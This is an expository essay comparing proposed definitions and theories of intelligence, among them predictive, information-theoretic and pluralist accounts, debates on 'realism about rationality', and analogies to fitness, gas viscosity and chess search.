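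One proposal divides whatever connects an agent's observations to its actions into three levels. The first is stored responses, as in a lookup table. The second is models the agent uses to work out a response, and the third is processes that revise those models. Under this proposal, only the third level counts as "intelligence". Suppose a woman finds fruit in a thorny tree that she can't climb, and knocks it down with a long branch. If she already understood branches and loose fruit, she only had to combine what she knew, which is the second level. She would need the third if she lost sight in one eye and had to relearn how to judge distances.

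This predicts how altered systems will behave. If we stop a robot from learning, it should work as well as before until something changes, such as a bent arm, and then do worse than a robot that can still learn. But we have no rule for calculating how much worse. The only suggested way to measure the third level is to put agents in new situations and see how they do, which gives us another behavioural score. The boundary between levels is also unclear. A language model with fixed weights can adapt during a conversation by using what it has already written, which we could describe as revising its models or merely using them.

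Joseph Chen's *On the universal definition of intelligence* proposes the Extended Predictive Hypothesis, which defines intelligence as "the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction". Suppose two people both expect a good olive harvest. One waits to buy oil until the price falls, while the other reserves all the olive presses and rents them out when everyone needs them. Their predictions are equally good, but the second person benefits more.

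Joseph Chen distinguishes slow predictions, which a system makes unprompted and updates with new evidence, from fast reactions such as dodging a truck. Benefiting from either depends on thinking of possible actions and judging how good their outcomes would be. The proposed tests measure results, even though these abilities sound like parts of a mechanism. For example, to compare a robot with a person at doing laundry in a simulated world, testers would ask each when to hang out the clothes and when to bring them in, then check how wet the clothes were. We could score the forecasts separately from the wetness, which is a start. But we have no rule for deriving one score from the other, and two equally good forecasters may differ in how willing they are to risk rain.

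The hypothesis also led Joseph Chen to deny that the AI agents businesses now use are intelligent, because they mostly react to what they receive. His claim is hard to reconcile with models that reason at length before acting and finish programming tasks that would take a person a day. Someone could still argue that these models are only reacting at length. To settle this, we would need to know how a slow prediction differs from a long reaction inside a system.

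Joseph Chen judges definitions by the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's four criteria: similarity to ordinary use, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. Defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres would be exact and simple but would have little to do with what people mean by the word. Some difference from ordinary use is acceptable. Zoologists stopped counting whales as fish because a narrower category was more useful, and a definition that supported good forecasts might likewise exclude some systems that we now call intelligent. But Carnap's criteria don't require deriving performance from structure, so a purely behavioural definition could meet them.

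*Intelligence as Useful Structure* comes closest to what prediction requires, because it defines a structural quantity mathematically:

C = I(M; Z | H)

Here M is the system's internal state, Z is whatever will matter to its goal, and H is what it has recently observed. The formula gives the number of bits by which knowing M reduces our uncertainty about Z when we already know H. The definition also includes efficiency, defined as the increase in C divided by the energy the system used to achieve it.

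The worked example is equivalent to a task in which an agent sees two lights, one that shows which of two levers will keep it alive and one that is irrelevant. Three agents learned different things from this task and then faced 1,000 new environments, each with one to four irrelevant lights.

| What the agent stored | Bits stored | Useful bits (C) | Success in training | New environments survived |
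|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state of the relevant light | 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| The state of both lights | 2 | 1 | 100% | 54% |
| The state of the irrelevant light | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0% |

The first two agents have the same amount of useful information and the same success in training, but the second survives in only about half of the new environments. We couldn't have predicted that difference from C. A rule that also counted the wasted bit might predict it, but the definition doesn't include such a rule.

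The proposal specifies results that would count against it. The quantity C should be a better guide to how systems adapt to new tasks than their size, their energy use or the total information they store. Improving a system's planning should also help it more reliably than just making it larger. These are demanding tests, because size has been a good guide to how well language models predict text. A third test, that adding irrelevant memory shouldn't increase C, is weaker because it follows from the definition, and only the effect on performance is an empirical question. Measuring C in realistic systems is an unsolved problem, and we would first have to list everything that matters to a system's goals.

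| Requirement | Three levels | Extended Predictive Hypothesis | Useful structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural quantities measured without the score | No | No, though testers can score forecasts separately | In simple examples |
| Rule that derives performance | No | No | No |
| Stated limits | In part | No | Yes |
| Correct forecasts after alterations | Direction only | None shown | Direction only, still to be tested |
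| Results that would refute it | None given | None given | Yes |

One difficulty with neural networks is that researchers haven't agreed on what their parts are. People who study the insides of trained networks look for "features", the things a network represents, and "circuits", which combine them. They often assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity, and that only a few features are active at once. Simon and colleagues list the formal definition of these terms as an open problem. Without agreed definitions, two researchers could examine the same network and disagree about whether it contains a planner.

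### Is intelligence more like momentum or like fitness?

Perhaps nobody has found the missing rule yet, or perhaps there isn't one. Ngo leaned towards the second view in 2018, when he contrasted momentum with evolutionary fitness. An object's momentum is its mass times its velocity, whatever the object is. If a 1,000 kg car moving at 20 metres a second hits a stationary car of the same mass and they lock together, we can calculate that the wreck will move at 10 metres a second.

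No equation like this gives the fitness of a hare. White fur helps it in snow and harms it on bare ground, and how much this matters depends on nearly everything else about the hare and its surroundings, including its speed and its predators. Ngo suspected that intelligence is more like fitness, because brains and neural networks are both messy. People cope with many problems that evolution never prepared them for, but this doesn't show that intelligence has an equation, because animals can also thrive in unfamiliar habitats and fitness still has no equation.

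He called the opposite view "realism about rationality", and later explained that his main doubt was about extreme cases. One hare can be fitter than another even if there is no such thing as a perfectly fit hare. If "perfectly rational" has no clear meaning either, studying ideal agents such as AIXI may tell us little about the systems people will build.

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, replied that a general theory can be simple even when every example of it is complicated. There is no simple equation for the coastline of Africa, but a fairly simple theory of planets could predict which shapes of continent are likely. Human intelligence is likewise one example among many. She expects a theory of intelligence to resemble computational complexity theory, which can describe how quickly the work grows as a problem gets larger, even if it doesn't provide the best program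 for solving it.

Another commenter doubted this because algorithms tend to get more complicated as they improve. The obvious way to multiply two square tables of numbers with n rows takes about n³ multiplications, while more complicated methods take about n^2.8 or even n^2.4. For tables with 1,000 rows, ignoring constant factors, the three methods take a billion, 250 million and 16 million multiplications. Faster methods may keep getting more complicated forever, and so may better ways of thinking. Kosoy answered that mathematicians could still prove that this happens, and that a theory of intelligence should predict how ability depends on the complexity of the program.

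Kosoy doesn't expect anyone to forecast exactly what an intelligent agent will do. A program that could predict every move a chess champion makes could play as well as the champion, so it would need comparable skill or far more computing power. But we can sometimes prove things about a program without running it, for example that it will eventually stop. Kosoy hopes similar proofs could guarantee that an AI system is safe in certain respects, even if nobody can foresee its individual decisions.

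Abram Demski, who was then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, agreed that rationality is closer to fitness than to momentum, but didn't think this made a theory of it less valuable. Biologists can't calculate a hare's fitness from its traits, but the theory of evolution still explains similarities among animals that would otherwise be baffling. *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page about the dispute, distinguishes two things he might mean by a precise theory: one that lets us understand agents well enough to build one from scratch, or one that lets us predict roughly what any given AI system will do. Demski apparently thinks the first would help with the second but wouldn't make the predictions exact.

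Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, doubts that a rough theory would help much. He thinks theories of rationality will always be imprecise, real AI systems are at least two steps removed from them, and people can seldom build that far on an imprecise theory. A ten-step argument has only a 35% chance of being entirely right if each step has a 90% chance of being right, compared with 99% if each step has a 99.9% chance. Shah would therefore rather study today's AI systems directly, much as we might learn how an antidepressant works by giving it to animals instead of refining the theory of evolutionary fitness.

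One reply was that errors don't have to accumulate, because engineers can design each layer of a system to tolerate failures in the one below. If three components are each right 90% of the time, the majority will be right about 97% of the time. This works only if their errors are independent, and a researcher with a mistaken idea of what planning is may make the same mistake at every step.

### What can biologists predict without a formula for fitness?

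Critics of evolutionary theory have long complained that "survival of the fittest" is circular. If the fittest organisms are defined as those that leave the most descendants, then it is true by definition that they do. In 1979 the philosophers Susan Mills and John Beatty replied that fitness is a propensity, meaning that it depends on how many descendants an organism can be expected to leave, given its constitution and surroundings, and not on how many it actually leaves. If lightning kills one of two identical twins before she has children, she was still as fit as her sister.

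Barack and Jaegle similarly call intelligence a disposition. Treating fitness as a disposition removes the circularity, because a fitter organism may then leave fewer descendants than a less fit one. But if we can estimate fitness only by counting descendants, we can forecast little beyond how similar organisms will do in similar surroundings. To predict the effect of a change, biologists need to know what an organism's traits do.

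The effects of the sickle-cell gene are known. People who inherit it from both parents become seriously ill, while those with a single copy are usually well and have some protection against malaria. Suppose that where malaria is present, people without the gene leave 15% fewer descendants than people with one copy, and people with two copies leave none. The gene's share of the population should then settle at 0.15/(0.15 + 1), or about 13%. If a government eliminates malaria, a single copy no longer brings any advantage, and after n generations the gene's share should fall to 0.13/(1 + 0.13n), which is less than 6% after ten generations.

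This is a precise forecast about a changed environment. It holds only under stated conditions, such as a large population in which people choose partners without regard to the gene, and it would be wrong if the gene's share stayed at 13%. We can make it only because researchers discovered that the gene protects against malaria. The 15% figure, though, would have to come from survival records, because nobody can calculate it from anatomy.

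Ngo is right that biologists have no general formula for fitness, but they can still predict a lot. They have exact equations for how a population changes given the fitness of each type, and they know in detail what affects fitness in particular cases. A theory of intelligence might take the same form.

### Simple principles or a collection of tricks?

How much of intelligence one theory could explain depends partly on whether intelligence follows from a few general principles or is a collection of solutions to particular problems. Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010) weighed the evidence for each view in *How Intelligible is Intelligence?*. The AI pioneer John McCarthy favoured the first view and suggested that human-level AI might need "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and .3 Manhattan Projects". The psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby favoured the second, and others have compared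 their model of the mind to a Swiss army knife.

One argument for general principles is that larger brains tend to go with greater intelligence among people, among rats and across species. Simply adding more of the same brain tissue would not help if intelligence were like a phone book, where no simple change to the first half produces the numbers in the second. Complex learning also evolved separately in several groups of animals, including crows, elephants and the relatives of the octopus, so it may not be very hard to evolve. Against this, people are much better at seeing and finding their way than at long mental arithmetic, as we would expect if they were adapting special-purpose skills to new uses.

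No learner can be better than every other in all possible worlds, according to a theorem much like Leike and Hutter's about agents. If every sequence of heads and tails were equally likely, the next toss would have an even chance of being heads whatever came before, and no way of guessing would beat any other. Learning works only where there are regularities to learn, so a theory that predicts a learner's performance has to describe both the learner and its surroundings. Some regularities are widespread. Simon and colleagues give the example of word frequencies. In many languages, the second most common word appears roughly half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on.

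Salamon and colleagues tentatively concluded that the evidence favoured intelligence being based on general principles rather than a collection of tricks. If it was, they expected human-level AI to come from a conceptual breakthrough, with little warning, and thought people might understand it well enough to show that it was safe. If intelligence was a collection of tricks, they expected gradual progress and systems that nobody fully understood.

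Events since then fit parts of both forecasts. Progress has been fairly steady, has relied heavily on additional computing power, and has produced models whose workings remain largely obscure. But much the same architecture and learning rule can produce a model that translates, writes programs and proves theorems, without developers assembling it trick by trick. Making models larger has also improved most of their abilities, as the argument from brain size would suggest. Salamon and colleagues had expected simple principles to lead to a design that people could understand. Instead, a fairly simple training method produces very complicated models, just as natural selection, which can be explained in a few sentences, produced the anatomy of a hare.

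### Is there one kind of intelligence or many?

A simple training method might produce the same kind of intelligence every time, or a different kind in each system. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes two views that researchers often hold without saying so. Intelligence realists think that a single universal process underlies all intelligence, that scientists can discover it, and that systems can be ranked by how closely they approach it. Intelligence pluralists deny all three claims. When larger models do better on many tests, realists tend to see progress towards general intelligence, while pluralists see developers getting better at passing tests that people designed.

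One of the pluralists' examples is the desert ant, which tracks how far and in which direction it has walked so it can head straight home across featureless ground. In a forest, where it would have to go around obstacles, landmarks would be a better guide. Realists reply that ants and people are solving the same problem, finding a route with incomplete information. Pluralists answer that this "problem" is just our way of describing what ants do.

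We can make good predictions about ants without settling that argument. In 2006 Matthias Wittlinger and colleagues caught desert ants that had walked 10 metres to food, and attached stilts to their legs. On the way home, the ants walked about 5 metres too far. Ants with shortened legs stopped about 4 metres short. We would expect this if ants measure distance by their steps, since the same number of steps covers more ground on longer legs. Researchers could measure an ant's leg length before it set off, and would have had to reject the theory if stilts had made no difference.

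If any strategy that works in its own surroundings counts as intelligent, as pluralism suggests, then every surviving species is intelligent. Oldenburg and colleagues accept that the word "intelligence" would then explain nothing, and suggest that other properties would be more useful, such as how dangerous a system is to others. We could manage without the word, but it is harder to accept the pluralists' further claim that comparing the intelligence of different systems is impossible or meaningless. We can at least put two animals on the same ground and see which gets home sooner, though the result might not hold elsewhere.

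Chilson and Schwitzgebel, whose view is close to pluralism, call AI "strange intelligence" because it is superhuman at some things and worse than people at others. This unevenness doesn't rule out a single underlying process, since one learning rule could produce very uneven abilities from uneven training data.

We would learn more from similarities inside the systems. Simon and colleagues describe evidence that as language models improve, their representations become more like those of image-recognition networks. If so, a theory of one network might also work for others. But the apparent similarity depends on how researchers measure it, and they don't yet know how widely it holds.

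### Could there be theories of some systems but not others?

In *On the Viscosity or Internal Friction of Air and Other Gases*, Maxwell began with gases because their simple laws suggested that their molecules were "less impeded by any complicated mechanism" than those of liquids and solids. His formula doesn't predict the viscosity of a liquid such as honey. Someone might have concluded from honey alone that viscosity has no simple theory, or expected from air alone that every substance would have one.

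Intelligence could be similar, with precise theories for some of its parts or some classes of system. For example, the limits on answering in a single pass apply only to transformers, just as Carnot's limit applies only to heat engines.

Programs that plan by searching ahead are another promising class. Suppose a chess program follows up 30 moves in each position. Looking three moves ahead means examining 30³ = 27,000 positions, and looking four moves ahead means examining 810,000. A computer ten times as fast therefore wouldn't let it search even one move further in the same time. If it followed up only the best five or six moves in each position, it could search about twice as far. We can predict this before anyone builds either version, but we can't predict how many games the program would win, because that also depends on how well it evaluates positions, whether it discards good moves,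 and who it plays.

A theory of a narrow class of systems can usually be more precise, but developers can easily build something outside the class. For example, a transformer that can write down intermediate steps is no longer bound by the limits on a single pass. A theory of gases also stops applying when a gas turns into a liquid, but physicists can look up the temperature and pressure at which this happens. A structural definition for a class of AI systems would have to specify which changes to a system take it outside the theory.
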